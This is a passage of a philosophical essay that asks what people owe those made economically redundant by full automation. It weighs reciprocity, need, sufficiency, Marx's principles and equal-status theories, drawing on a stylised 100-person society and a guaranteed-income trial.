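Lister thinks fairness depends on what other people do because fair sharing matters for the relationship it creates, in which people recognize one another as equals. One person can't create that relationship alone, though they could reduce inequality alone if it were bad in itself. Someone who could contribute but refuses fails to recognize the others as equals, while someone who can't contribute shows no disrespect. The limit therefore excludes only people who are unwilling to contribute, and severely disabled people have a claim to the benefits of cooperation like anyone else. Lister accepts the unwelcome result that beings wholly incapable of such a relationship are owed humanity rather than justice.

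Other duties hold whether or not the other person would reciprocate. People must not torture a torturer, and they must save a drowning man if they can do so with little sacrifice, even if he would have let them drown. Lister explains that these duties arise because a life or great suffering is at stake, apart from any relationship. Lister (2019), in *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives*, adds that some duties are also owed to third parties. For example, feeding a surfer's family is partly a duty to the children, who have not refused to work.

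People who refuse to work are therefore still owed aid, but perhaps not a lifelong income. In his 2020 essay, Lister counts "duties of assistance" among the duties that reciprocity limits, which fits his earlier view only if assistance in that essay goes beyond rescue. His later book also allows for unconditional duties of justice, according to New Books Network's *Andrew Lister, "Justice and Reciprocity" (Oxford UP, 2024)*. The 2010 paper's example of such a duty is helping to establish just institutions, which people must do even when others do nothing, as long as the burden is reasonable.

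### Sixty workers, then ten, then none

Suppose machines take over the work of the 100-person society in stages, so that it needs 60 full-time workers at first, then 10, and finally none. A full-time week is 40 hours, and 80 of the 100 people are able to work. Suppose also, for now, that each of those 80 can do any job.

| Full-time workers needed | Total hours a week | Equal share for each of the 80 | Extra work for each of the other 79 if one person refuses |
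|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2,400 | 30 hours | about 23 minutes a week |
| 10 | 400 | 5 hours | about 4 minutes a week |
| 0 | 0 | none | none |

The exploitation objection is strong when the society needs 60 workers. If 20 able people go surfing, the other 60 must each work 40 hours a week instead of 30, and they can fairly complain that they are giving up those ten hours so that others can surf. But this complaint holds only if the surfers could have had jobs. If employers would rather hire 60 people for 40 hours than 80 people for 30, then 20 people are idle because nobody will hire them, and on Lister's view they have not refused work.

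*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of how unconditional payments affect work, run by the research organisation OpenResearch in Texas and Illinois. Non-profit organisations paid 1,000 people, chosen at random from 3,000 participants, $1,000 a month for three years with no conditions. The other 2,000 received $50 a month. All participants were between 21 and 40 at recruitment and had low household incomes, averaging about $29,900 a year, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40%.

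The people who received $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the others (1.3 hours according to the surveys), a drop of roughly 5%. The share of them in work was 4.1 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much as they did. If all 80 able people in the 60-worker society cut their 30 hours by 5%, it would lose 120 hours a week, the work of three full-time people. Somebody would have to make up for that, but it is much less than the society would lose if 20 people surfed instead of working.

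The results give little support to the hope that people would use the free time to contribute in other ways. They spent it mostly on leisure, and Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even a small average increase in childcare. One recipient who had been working 72 hours a week took a break and mostly played a game. There were exceptions. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* describes a mother who quit work to teach her three children at home after two of them were diagnosed with autism and ADHD. Single parents worked 2.8 hours a week less, though that figure comes from an exploratory analysis.

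The payments lasted only three years and went to a small number of people, while nearly everyone else still had to earn a living. A permanent payment to everyone might change habits more, and the effects on work did grow during the trial before perhaps narrowing towards the end. Taxpayers also didn't have to fund the payments, so the trial couldn't measure the resentment that Anderson expects from people who do. Catarina Neves notes that little has been written on how far such experiments can challenge the reciprocity objection. The experiments can help estimate the size of the burden, but people will still disagree about whether it is fair. They also aren't relevant to a society that needs no workers, because a drop in hours there burdens nobody.

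When the society needs only ten workers, an equal share is five hours a week, and each person who refuses adds about four minutes a week to everyone else's work. Enforcing the rule could easily take more work than it recovers. Two full-time inspectors would work 80 hours a week, so they would have to get 16 people back to work to break even.

It may not be possible to share the work equally. If the work is keeping the machines safe and takes years of training, a few specialists will have to do it. Whether they owe the others something or the others owe them depends on the jobs. Suppose there are ten jobs that each pay 60 units a year, and more than enough qualified people would do them for 20. The extra 40 units per job are employment rent. Sharing the total of 400 among all 100 people would give each person 4 units, a third of what a decent life requires. If the work is so dull and dangerous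 that nobody will do it even for 60 units, there is no rent to share, and the other 90 people owe the ten workers higher pay or a turn at doing the work themselves.

The ten specialists might also threaten to stop working unless they receive most of what the machines make. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that people who truly accepted Rawls's difference principle would not demand extraordinary pay for ordinary work. Lister replies that a specialist can't be expected to forgo such pay without assurance that others in her position would do the same. He denies that accepting market wages is an unconditionally wrong form of exploitation. If he is right, the remedy is to tax all ten specialists rather than appeal to each one's conscience.

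When the society needs nobody's work, no worker has to support a surfer. A person could still add 1 unit a year by working, and a very strict reading of White's rule might require her to. But if the 100 people shared that unit equally, each would get only 0.01 units more, which hardly justifies making her work for a year.

Employment rents disappear at this stage too. The market price of a year of anyone's labour is one unit, so there are no well-paid jobs for some people to keep from others, and the 95 can claim nothing on the argument that jobs are assets. Van Parijs's argument still applies to land and inherited wealth, which now account for almost all output.

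### What happens to the condition

A machine now clears the village road every night. The man who used to stay in bed and the neighbour who used to shovel both have a clear road in the morning, and neither has refused to do anything. In that sense, both meet the condition that people do their part if they can. Since everyone now meets this condition automatically, it no longer distinguishes people who are willing to work from people who are not.

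Lister writes that whether a rich country must share with poor countries depends on whether they could be counted on to share fairly if their positions were reversed. One could ask the same about the 95 and the owners. If the 95 owned the machines, some would probably share them and others would probably keep everything. Their current behavior can't show who would do which, because people usually showed willingness by working, and machines now do the work. Those who worked in the old economy have at least given some evidence in their favor. Their grandchildren have had no chance to do so, but that is no reason to assume they would keep everything.

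The duty to work seems best described as suspended. An army reservist who stays at home in peacetime is not neglecting his duty, but the army can still call him up. Similarly, if a solar storm stopped the machines, society would need workers again, and anyone who then refused to work would be exploiting the rest. Until that happens, requiring people to work for their share has no point, because the requirement is meant to protect workers from having to support idlers, and there are no workers.

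This removes an objection to paying the 95 but doesn't show that anyone owes them anything. White's work requirement was a condition on a share that people could claim on the separate ground of equal opportunity. Rawls's principles were for dividing the benefits of cooperation. An owner could say that if machines do everything, there is no cooperation left and so nothing to divide. Lister partly supports this, since he thinks a principle as egalitarian as the difference principle makes sense only for the benefits of cooperation.

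The 95 cooperate by obeying the law, keeping out of the factories and treating the owners' titles as valid, though the owner assumes that only work counts as cooperation. The owners rely on this cooperation unless machines guard everything. Even then, all 100 people live under the same property rules. Lister holds that people who interact in any way have a duty to help establish just institutions to govern their interaction. If so, the 95 can demand fair rules of ownership. Reciprocity alone does not settle how many units those rules should give them.

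Van Donselaar's test for parasitism gives a number only after someone has decided what belongs to the owners. The owners would be better off without the 95 if they had to give them 12 units each, so the result depends on whether the 95 would be worse off without the owners. If the machines disappeared with the owners but the land and the old tools remained, the 95 could go back to making 20 units each. A payment of 12 units would then leave them worse off than if the owners had never existed, and they could hardly be called parasites. At 25 units each, they would count as parasites. But if the machines remained without the owners, the 95 could have about 210 units each, and even an equal share of 200 would not make them parasites.

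At this stage, only the owners can still refuse to do their part, which is to share. The tax that funds the floor of 12 units would leave each of them with 3,772 units instead of 4,000. An owner who expects the 95 to respect her property but won't pay the tax accepts the benefits of fair dealing without offering any in return. On Lister's account, this kind of unwillingness weakens a person's claim to fair treatment by others.

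### A duty to be useful

Some people will feel that everyone should still try to be useful, even if nobody needs their labour. Sticker, in *Kant on Being a Useful Member of the World and Universal Basic Income*, finds such a duty in Kant and argues that a UBI makes it easier to fulfil than conditional welfare does. Sticker describes the duty as ethical, and for Kant, other people may not compel anyone to fulfil a purely ethical duty. Someone who spends his life surfing might therefore be failing morally and still have a right to his income.

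If affective care remains human work, people will have at least one way to be useful. Suppose ten dying people each want company for 20 hours a week. Each of the 80 able people would then owe two and a half hours a week, and anyone who refused would leave more for the rest. The exploitation objection would apply again, with carers in place of workers. But compulsion would often defeat the purpose, because a dying woman who wants someone to care about her gains little from a visitor who comes only to avoid a fine. It may be better to thank and reward the people who come, and to ask everyone else to take on some of the visitors' other duties.

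Civic roles may survive full automation because people may still want to judge one another and vote on laws themselves, even if a machine might reach more accurate verdicts and draft better laws. A duty to serve on a jury for a week each year would then be a real duty, because if too few people came, others would have to serve more often or give up jury trials.

Danaher, by contrast, argues in *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* that withdrawing from the demands of economic life could be a way to flourish once machines do the work. He discusses the hikikomori, people in Japan who withdraw from society and stay at home for long periods, though he doesn't want to trivialise what many regard as a serious mental health condition. Someone who withdraws from economic life in this way doesn't burden any worker, but she may still have duties to her community and family, such as serving on a jury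 or visiting her mother.

A government that disliked idleness could also invent duties. It might pay the 12 units only to people who spend 20 hours a week sweeping streets that machines have already swept. This sweeping would not reduce anyone else's work, so a person who refused would not be exploiting anyone. It would only mark some people as deserving respect and the rest as not. Officials would also have to check up on everyone. Anderson has doubts about UBI, but she credits it with avoiding demeaning and intrusive conditions of this kind.

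A defender of compulsory sweeping could say that people need a routine and a sense of purpose. That is a good reason to offer the work to anyone who wants it, but not to withhold food from those who don't. A compulsory yearly drill in running the water supply by hand would be easier to justify, because if the machines failed, people who had skipped the drill would have to rely on those who had attended.

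## Need: what it secures and where it stops

Fair reciprocity doesn't rule out paying the 95 once nobody has to work, but it doesn't give a reason to pay them. The most obvious reason to pay them is that without food and shelter they will suffer and die, whatever they have or haven't done for others. This argument from need is the simplest form of subject-centred justice, the view that claims of justice rest on what a being is or needs rather than on what it can give back.

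People want many things they don't need, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares several accounts of the difference. David Wiggins holds that a need matters morally when going without does grave harm, nothing is likely to change that, and hardly anything else would do instead. Harry Frankfurt asks whether a person could give up the desire. A collector who must have a rare stamp could stop wanting it, but a sick woman needs her medicine whether she wants it or not. In *To Have a Need*, Colton (2023) finds Wiggins's account inadequate and explains need by how the quality of a person's life depends on having the thing. Food and shelter count as needs on all these accounts.

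David Miller includes more, because he thinks people are harmed when they can't live a minimally decent life in their own society. Someone in a technologically advanced society therefore needs to be able to read as well as eat. The 12 units a year in the 100-person society are based on this standard, and bare survival would take less.

The five owners need food as much as anyone, but they already have it. A need gives others a reason to act only while it is unmet, so need supports a claim for the 95 but doesn't entitle the owners to anything more.

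### Grave need and cheap relief

The argument from need runs as follows:

1. Without 12 units a year, each of the 95 will suffer serious harm.
2. The owners can supply those units cheaply.
3. Supplying them would cost the owners nothing of comparable importance.
4. People who can prevent serious harm cheaply, and without a comparable loss, have a duty to do so.
5. So the owners have a duty to supply the 12 units.

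Full automation makes the premises about cost much easier to accept. In the old economy a worker made 20 units and needed 12, so five workers together had 40 to spare, enough to support three other people. The five owners can support all 95 other people, and providing the floor for everyone takes 6% of output instead of 60%. Each owner gives up 228 units and keeps more than 300 times what a decent life requires. If four of them refused, the fifth could support all 95 alone and still keep 2,860 units.

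The general premise about duty is more controversial. Ralph Waldo Emerson, who grudged every cent he gave to strangers, asked "Are they my poor?" Soran Reader held that need creates a duty only within a relationship. She counted even a brief encounter as a relationship, to explain why a passer-by must help a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this doesn't work well when the victim is unconscious, because the "encounter" is then just somebody being close enough to help. It concludes that need alone can create duties between strangers.

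That conclusion is safest where life or serious bodily harm is at stake. If survival takes 5 units a year, a duty between strangers might cover only those 5, not the full 12. But many people think that states owe their own citizens more than they owe outsiders. Since the owners and the 95 live in one society, the full 12 units are easier to defend than they would be if the owners lived abroad.

Brian Barry raised a different objection, that need has no moral force of its own because what matters is always the purpose the needed thing serves. Even if he is right, this weakens the argument from need only slightly, since the purpose here is to keep people from serious harm.

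### Marx's two principles

The best-known principle of distribution by need comes from Marx's *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875). Marx describes two phases of a communist society, in which the means of production belong to everyone.

In the first phase, society sets aside part of its output for new equipment, reserves, administration, schools, health care and people unable to work. It divides the rest according to how much labour each person contributes. A worker receives a certificate for the hours she worked and exchanges it for goods that took the same amount of labour to make. Marx thinks this is better than capitalism but still defective. It treats natural ability as a privilege, because a stronger person can supply more labour. It also ignores differences in need, so a worker with four children gets no more than a single worker who contributes the same labour.

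In the later phase, the rule is "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs!" Marx thinks a society can adopt it only after work has become something people want for its own sake and wealth flows "more abundantly".

Full automation makes the first rule unworkable. If machines make all the goods and all the machines, producing the goods takes no labour, so a certificate for an hour's work has no definite value. The fund for people unable to work, a minor deduction in Marx's scheme, would have to support nearly everyone.

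Philosophers disagree about how much abundance the second rule requires. G. A. Cohen took Marx to mean limitless abundance, in which nobody has to give up anything for anyone else, and thought the limits of the natural world made this impossible. Kandiyali (2023), in *What makes communism possible?*, replies that "more abundantly" only means more than in nineteenth-century capitalism. On his reading, people need enough to develop and use their abilities, and they provide it for one another because they find doing so fulfilling.

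An output of 20,000 units falls short of Cohen's standard but could meet Kandiyali's, because everyone could have 200. Kandiyali's Marx, unlike Cohen's, would still regret full automation, because people would receive what they need but lose the fulfilment of providing it for each other.

The phrase "from each according to his ability" could still seem to exclude the 95, whose abilities are no longer useful. Gilabert, in *The Socialist Principle “From Each According To Their Abilities…”*, reads it as a kind of condition, under which a person's claims can depend on making an appropriate effort to contribute. But the condition concerns effort, not results, and someone with nothing useful to do hasn't failed to make an effort. Gilabert also suggests that, regardless of effort, people may have a claim to what they need to subsist and to take part in politics. Kandiyali, in *Marx, Communism, and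 Basic Income*, instead reads the phrase as a prediction that people will work because they want to, while what they receive doesn't depend on what they give. On that reading, full automation might falsify the prediction, but "to each according to his needs" would still apply.

Marx held that the division of goods follows from who owns the means of production. He would therefore have thought it a mistake to debate a guaranteed minimum before asking why five people own the machines.

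### Very costly needs

Food for the 95 is cheap, but medical care may not be. Suppose ten people each need treatment that costs 1,000 units a year. Together they would need 10,000 units a year, more than eight times the cost of the floor for all 100 people. Automation should make existing treatments cheaper, but it should also produce new ones, each of which creates a claim that nobody could have made before.

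Roger Crisp argued that relieving one person's severe pain matters more than giving a chocolate to each of any number of rich people. In *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, Widerquist (2010) accepts that this sounds right as a single choice, but points out that societies face such choices repeatedly. Lowering the speed limit by one mile an hour slightly inconveniences drivers and prevents a few terrible injuries. The same reasoning supports each further reduction, perhaps until there are no cars.

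He assumes that society can give every healthy person enough to live on, that it can never bring every sick or injured person up to a sufficient level, and that more spending would always help some of them. If getting people up to that level has absolute priority over benefits to anyone above it, everything left after providing the minimum must go to harder and harder cases. In the 100-person society, everyone, including the owners, would live on the minimum of 12 units and no more, and the other 18,800 would go to medicine and safety.

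The argument from need faces a similar problem. An owner never loses anything comparable to another person's life when one more unit is taken from her, so repeating the argument could justify taking nearly everything she has. Counting her total sacrifice instead of each step doesn't help much, because an owner who goes from 4,000 units to 200 still hasn't lost anything comparable to a life. The claims of need therefore stop at 6% of output only if people are healthy or their treatment is cheap.

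To set a limit, Ronald Dworkin proposed that society pay for the medical care most people would have insured themselves for if they hadn't known what illnesses they would get. If each person has a 1 in 100 chance every year of needing a treatment that costs 1,000 units, insurance would cost about 10 units a year. A person with 200 units would probably buy it, but a person with 12 could not buy it and still live decently. We therefore can't apply the test until we know how much people have to spend. Dworkin's theory starts from an equal division of resources, which the owners would dispute.

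People can also create costly needs through their own choices, for instance by gambling away their 12 units in January. Luck egalitarians, who think people should bear the consequences of their choices but not of bad luck, would deny the gambler compensation. Elizabeth Anderson criticized them for abandoning careless people. Full automation makes generosity easier, because paying the gambler a second time would take 0.06% of output.

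### Needs that rise with wealth

A fixed floor of 12 units may stop being enough. Suppose the courts, clinics and shops of the 100-person society start dealing only with people who own a device that costs 3 units a year. Anyone without it can't see a doctor or buy bread. On Miller's account everyone now needs the device, so the floor should rise to 15 units.

The floor should rise when new wealth changes what people must have to take part in ordinary life, not whenever the owners buy something new. Skeptics suspect that "needs" of this kind are only desires that society has come to expect people to satisfy. But once ordinary life requires a device, life becomes much harder for people without it, which isn't true of an owner's yacht.

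Governments often avoid this question by defining poverty as an income below some percentage of the median. That measure fails in the 100-person society. If the owners take everything, the median income is 0, so 60% of the median is also 0, and nobody counts as poor. Using 60% of the average instead would put the line at 120 units, and bringing everyone up to it would take 60% of output. Defending that line means arguing for much more equality, which would need more support than the fact that people are in need.

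### Enough, and the other 94%

Frankfurt argued in 1987 that it matters morally whether everyone has enough, not whether everyone has the same. This view is called sufficientarianism. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* describes two claims that usually go with it. The positive claim is that there are especially weighty reasons to make sure people have enough. The negative claim is that once everyone does, no principle of distribution applies to what is left.

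Frankfurt's view explains why the poverty of the 95 under "owners take all" seems so much worse than the gap between an owner with 4,000 units and another with 3,000. It gives less guidance once everyone has 12. If better machines then produced another 1,000 units, need would give no reason to prefer sharing them with everyone over letting the owners keep them all, or the reverse.

This silence is a serious objection only to the negative claim. *Why not More Equality?* distinguishes being indifferent to inequality above the threshold from being agnostic about it. An indifferent sufficientarian must accept that a society with 3,772 units for each owner and 12 for everyone else is as just as one with 200 for all. An agnostic one can insist on the floor now and leave the other 94% to a different principle, such as common ownership of what the machines are made from. The agnostic position is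 easier to defend, because the reasons for preventing starvation don't show that nothing else matters.

Sufficientarians have also disagreed about how strong the positive claim is. Knight argues in *Enough Is Too Much* that justice does not allow giving "enough" absolute priority, because the number of people who could benefit from other uses of the resources also matters, as do responsibility and desert. Knight suggests weighing sufficiency against these considerations, which would avoid Widerquist's social maximum and still support a strong claim to the 12 units, since there is so little to weigh against it.

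### A right or a gift

The argument from need ends in a duty, which can be one of justice or of beneficence. In *Justice and Assistance*, Valentini (2009) names a third mark of justice besides rights and enforceability: the duty holds even when fulfilling it requires a large sacrifice. A young musician whose only valuable possession is an old piano doesn't have to sell it to save a few children from starvation, but she does have a duty to sell it if that is the only way she can repay a debt.

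The argument from need requires people to help only when helping takes little sacrifice, so it seems to support a duty of beneficence rather than justice. Gilabert denies that this limit distinguishes the two. Justice must take account of the person who gives as well as the person who receives. A debtor, for example, doesn't have to sell his home and gamble the proceeds in a casino, even if that is his only chance of paying tomorrow.

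The recipients have a lot at stake in this dispute. Valentini imagines a couple who support several children in a distant country. The couple could have given the money to another charity without wronging those children. If the owners have only a duty of assistance, each could likewise choose whom to feed, and a man whom nobody chose would have no particular owner to complain about.

The difference would also show after a year in which the machines broke down and the owners couldn't pay the 12 units. A person who fails to pay a debt because of hardship still owes it when her finances recover, and may owe compensation too. So if the 95 have a right to the floor, the owners must make up the missed payments later, but if the floor is assistance, the 95 have no claim to them.

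Valentini distinguishes duties of justice, which settle what belongs to whom, from duties of assistance, which are met from what rightfully belongs to the giver. On this view, whether the 95 have a right to the floor depends on whether the owners rightfully own all 20,000 units. Robert Nozick would say they do if they acquired the machines legitimately, and that need matters to justice only when someone has caused it by violating rights, for example through robbery. Gilabert thinks poor children can be entitled to the part of rich people's pre-tax income that would pay for the children's schooling. By the same reasoning, each owner would never have fully owned 228 of her units.

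Need can sometimes outweigh property even when nobody disputes who the owner is. In another of Gilabert's examples, the only way to get a mortally wounded person to hospital is to take someone's car without consent, and saving the life may matter more than the owner's right to the car. An owner who objects to the tax has to say why her claim to 228 units outweighs the lives of 19 people. This is a strong case for making her pay, but it doesn't quite establish a standing right, because taking a car in an emergency doesn't make it yours, and the 95 will need food every year.

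A standing right matters most to someone whose food and housing depend on another person's discretion. Adam Smith thought this dependence tends to "corrupt and enervate and debase the mind", and that people escape it by trading as equals. Marx thought workers who own nothing but their labour can live only with the owners' "permission". Under full automation, the 95 can't use Smith's remedy because they have almost nothing to sell, and the owners no longer need their labour.

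Part of what is wrong with such a life is the lack of economic security, which Len Doyal and Ian Gough include among human needs. A woman who could lose her home whenever she annoys her benefactor doesn't have that security. An owner might also decide what she needs and give her parcels instead of units she can spend. Regular payments that no owner can stop would solve both problems.

But suppose her benefactor is generous, lets her choose what she wants and will certainly never stop giving. She has everything on any list of needs, yet she still depends on someone else's permission. If she has a complaint, it is that she lacks equal standing, and a theory based only on need can't explain that complaint.

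## Equal status and rights: claims that do not depend on usefulness

Theories of equal status hold that people have claims on one another because of what they are, so nobody can lose those claims by ceasing to be useful. These theories can also explain what is wrong with depending on even the kindest benefactor: the two do not stand as equals, as adults should.

### Reciprocity and subject-centred justice

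In a 1990 essay, excerpted in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004), the philosopher Allen Buchanan contrasted theories of justice as reciprocity with subject-centred theories. Theories of justice as reciprocity accept what he calls the reciprocity thesis, that only people who contribute to the gains from cooperation, or at least can, have rights to social resources. Gauthier derives the thesis from self-interest, while others derive it from fairness among contributors. Unlike Lister, this second group does not excuse people who are unable to contribute. In either version, a person's rights depend on her power to affect others. Subject-centred theories instead base her rights on her needs, or on capacities unrelated to bargaining.

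Buchanan distinguishes the reciprocity thesis from a milder one about who has a claim to the proceeds of a particular venture. If four friends start a bakery, perhaps only they have a claim to its profits. Someone can accept this and still think that a stranger who never baked anything has a general right to eat. The reciprocity thesis rules out that general right. If it covers all moral rights and not just rights to goods, as Gauthier thinks, then contributors would not violate anyone's rights by testing bullets on people who can't contribute.

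### Who decides who can contribute

Buchanan's other objection, which matters more for automation, is that whether a person can contribute depends partly on the cooperative scheme she lives under. Someone with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to hold a job in a society that relies on written instructions, but might manage well among hunter-gatherers. More complicated rules can raise output while excluding some people. Choosing the rules therefore means deciding whose interests count for more, which is a question of justice that a theory can't resolve if it takes the set of contributors as given.

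The choice to automate is a choice of this kind. Suppose the 100-person society could have kept its old tools, or bought machines that double what each person makes, or bought the machines that replace people:

| Scheme | Total output | What a year of one person's labour adds |
|---|---|---|
| Old tools | 2,000 | 20 |
| Machines that help people | 4,000 | 40 |
| Machines that replace people | 20,000 | 1 |

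If people may claim only what their labour adds, the 95 have no grounds for complaint under any of the three schemes. They also have no grounds to object to a switch from the first scheme to the third, even though they would lose 19 of their 20 units.

A subject-centred theory can compare the schemes by how people fare under them. It does not have to favor the first two, because the third produces so much more. But anyone who defends the third scheme because it produces more has a reason to share the gain, and a floor of 12 units would give the 95 none of it.

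Putting some people at a disadvantage is not always unjust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013) gives the example of a city that spends most of its arts budget on a concert hall instead of a museum. Deaf residents lose out, but whether this is unjust depends on what else they have and what the alternative would cost. By that test, automation isn't unjust merely because it makes people redundant. Leaving them with nothing is much harder to defend, because a guaranteed minimum would cost so little in a fully automated economy.

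A note in *The Morality of Inclusion* (Buchanan, 1993), an essay about who may leave whom out of a new state or economy, adds a more limited ground for a claim. Even if nobody has a general duty to include others, people who have cooperated for a long time may legitimately expect to continue. Neither side should then end the cooperation suddenly and on its own, without compensation or some arrangement to reduce the harm. This would give the 95 a claim if the owners dismissed them without either, but it would not help grandchildren who had never worked with anyone.

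A supporter of reciprocity can accept part of Buchanan's objection. In *The Limits of Reciprocity*, Schmidtz (2012) considers the objection and holds that any single principle is at most one element of justice, though principles of reciprocity are at the core of a just society. His position is sensible, but it requires dropping the word "only" from the contribution premise.

### Severe disability as a test case

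Long before AI, severe disability was the test case behind the Vulnerability Objection. Stated in full against the reciprocity thesis, the objection goes like this:

1. Some people are born with disabilities so severe that they will never be able to contribute.
2. Others can treat these people unjustly, for example by denying them support in a rich society.
3. If only those who can contribute have claims of justice, nobody can treat these people unjustly.
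4. So it is false that only those who can contribute have claims of justice.

Gauthier would reject the premise that people who produce nothing can be treated unjustly. Buchanan defends it by pointing to ordinary moral judgment and to American law, which gives every person the same basic rights. Even lawyers who disagree about whether a fetus is a person agree that a person does not have to be useful to have these rights.

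The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have often used disability as a convenient way to test intuitions and paid little attention to disabled scholars and activists. Many disabled people contribute a great deal, and others would if employers hired them. The argument concerns only people who could not contribute under any arrangement.

Rawls's theory has trouble with these cases too. He asked what principles people would choose in an "original position", where they don't know their own place in society. But he assumed that everyone they represent can cooperate fully throughout adult life, and he left severe disability for legislators to deal with later. The choosers therefore know that they don't represent severely disabled people, and have no selfish reason to provide for them. If "cooperating fully" means doing productive work, the choosers wouldn't represent the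 95 either. Sean Aas suggests counting compliance with basic social institutions as a contribution, in which case the choosers would represent the 95.

Lister discusses two defenders of the social contract, who give different replies. Samuel Freeman argues that critics confuse the choosers in the original position, who look after their own interests, with the citizens who use it to think about justice and need not be self-interested. Rawls held that others owe justice to anyone with a sense of justice, whether or not they benefit from that person. To cover the costs of disability, Freeman would add Dworkin's hypothetical insurance at the stage when legislators write the laws.

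Jonathan Quong concedes more to the critics. He accepts that the principles for "fully contributing members of society" do not cover people who can't contribute, and he bases their claim on a natural duty to help people in distress. Where helping takes the joint effort of many people, he argues, the state may compel each to do their part.

Lister thinks both replies look improvised, as though the theory had been adjusted to fit a prior conviction that disabled people have claims. He also objects that, on Quong's view, severely disabled people would have no claim to any share if there were no duty to aid.

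If a sense of justice is enough for full membership, as Freeman says, the 95 remain full members, and the difference principle could entitle them to far more than 12 units. If full membership requires productive contribution, the egalitarian scheme no longer covers them once the machines arrive, and they have only a claim to aid, which may not exceed the floor.

### Healthy people with no useful work

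Severely disabled people and healthy redundant people are alike in an important respect, since neither group chose to be unable to contribute. Some theorists of disability argue that many of the difficulties disabled people face arise from a mismatch between their characteristics and surroundings that suit other people. Under full automation, workplaces would suit machines, so everyone would face this mismatch. A year of a blind accountant's labour would be worth 1 unit, the same as a sighted accountant's.

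In other respects the healthy have a stronger case. They can reason, object, make agreements and vote, so they are included even under a theory that limits justice to people with these abilities. They are also cheaper to support. Someone with a severe disability may need expensive care and equipment to do what others do unaided, whereas one of the 95 can live as well on 12 units as an owner could on the same amount.

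But one argument for supporting disabled people does not apply to the 95. Lawrence Becker suggests that even selfish, hard-bargaining people would agree to provide for disability, because they or those they love may become disabled. An owner who becomes disabled still owns her machines, so she would need some other reason to worry about ending up among the 95, such as the risk that she goes bankrupt or that a reckless son loses the family's wealth.

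Ramps, interpreters and flexible hours can bring many disabled people into work, but nothing short of banning the machines would make the 95 useful to production again. Buchanan and several co-authors compared a society that redesigned itself to include people with cognitive disabilities to a family that plays only card games a small child can follow. The adults will get tired of such simple games, and banning useful machines to keep everyone employed is open to the same objection.

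The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that a family can play several games, and nobody has to play all of them. A society could likewise leave production to machines and still make sure everyone has a place in its politics, courts, sports and festivals. Lister argues that justice requires accommodations for disabled citizens mainly because, without them, they would repeatedly have to depend on particular people who don't depend on them in return. A secure income would protect the 95 from the same kind of dependence.

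### Kant on price and dignity

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something has a price if an equivalent can replace it, and a dignity if nothing can. He said skill and diligence in work have a market price. Automation lowers that price for the 95 from 20 units to 1. But their dignity depends on their capacity to govern themselves by moral law, and automation does not affect that capacity.

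Dignity mainly gives a person the right never to be treated merely as a means, however little her labour is worth. It doesn't by itself entitle her to any particular number of units. But Kant also wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that the state may tax the wealthy to support people who can't meet their most basic needs. A Kantian can therefore defend a tax that keeps the 95 alive, and perhaps one that provides the full floor, but would need a further argument for an equal share.

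In the same book, Kant denied the vote to servants, to all women and to anyone else whose living depended on another person's arrangements. He made an exception for dependence on the state. By that rule, if the 95 lived on the owners' gifts, they would keep their dignity but lose the vote. Hardly anyone now accepts this disqualification, but Kant's worry about dependence is still a good reason to pay the floor from public funds.

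### Nussbaum's capabilities

Kant ties dignity to rational agency, which leaves the status of people with severe cognitive disabilities in doubt. Martha Nussbaum, in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), starts from a broader idea of a human being as an animal with needs as well as reason. She lists ten central capabilities, or things that people should be able to do and be, including bodily health, practical reason, friendship and other social ties, play, and control over one's surroundings. In her view, a society that leaves any citizen below an adequate level of any of the ten is not fully just.

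This secures a threshold that requires more than food and shelter. A man with 12 units a year but no friends and no say in how he lives would fall below it. Lister observes that Nussbaum's "ample social minimum" is less egalitarian than Rawls's difference principle. For some capabilities, though, only equality is adequate. For example, giving someone half a vote would be an insult even if it were enough to influence an election.

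Her list also includes the right to seek employment on an equal basis with others. Under full automation, everyone could have this right equally, but nobody would find a job worth having. She would have to revise the list or look for other sources of what people valued in employment.

### Kittay's argument from dependency

Eva Kittay, the mother of a daughter with severe cognitive disabilities, criticises the picture of society as an agreement among independent adults. In *Love's Labor* (1999) she argues roughly as follows:

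1. Everyone needs care at some time in order to survive.
2. People who give that care must often put aside their own interests, so they can't compete on equal terms with people who don't.
3. A society that relies on their care while leaving them to bear its costs treats them unfairly.
4. So a just society must support both the people who need care and the people who give it.

Kittay argues that a person has a claim to care because they are some mother's child, whether or not they are useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her complaint that people in relationships of dependency "fall outside the conceptual perimeters of Rawls's egalitarianism".

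Her argument justifies support that varies with need, with more for an infant and the woman who looks after him than for a healthy adult living alone. It also removes some of the shame of being among the 95, because everybody has lived on what others provide. It applies less to healthy adults who need an income but no care. If machines take over feeding and washing, fewer people will have to sacrifice their own interests to look after someone. The argument for supporting carers would then apply mostly to affective care, if that remains human work.

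### From equal status to equal shares

None of these three arguments shows by itself that each person is owed 200 units. Equal status supports that conclusion only with a further premise, such as that nobody has a better claim to the machines' output than anybody else. The owners will dispute that premise by pointing to their property.

One could also argue that very unequal shares undermine equal status. With the floor in place, each owner has 3,772 units, while the other 95 people have 1,140 between them. One owner could outspend all of them combined three times over in a lawsuit or an election. This is a good reason to reduce the gap, or to keep money out of courts and campaigns, but it doesn't show that 200 is the right amount.

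### When usefulness became a measure of lives

In 1920 the lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche argued in *Permitting the Destruction of Life Unworthy of Life* that German law should allow the killing of some people with severe mental disabilities. Hoche called such people "ballast existences" and counted the cost of keeping them in institutions. He wrote that this expense had not been a pressing question in more prosperous times, but he compared Germany after its defeat to a difficult expedition with no room for members at half strength. Binding ruled out killing anyone who wanted to live.

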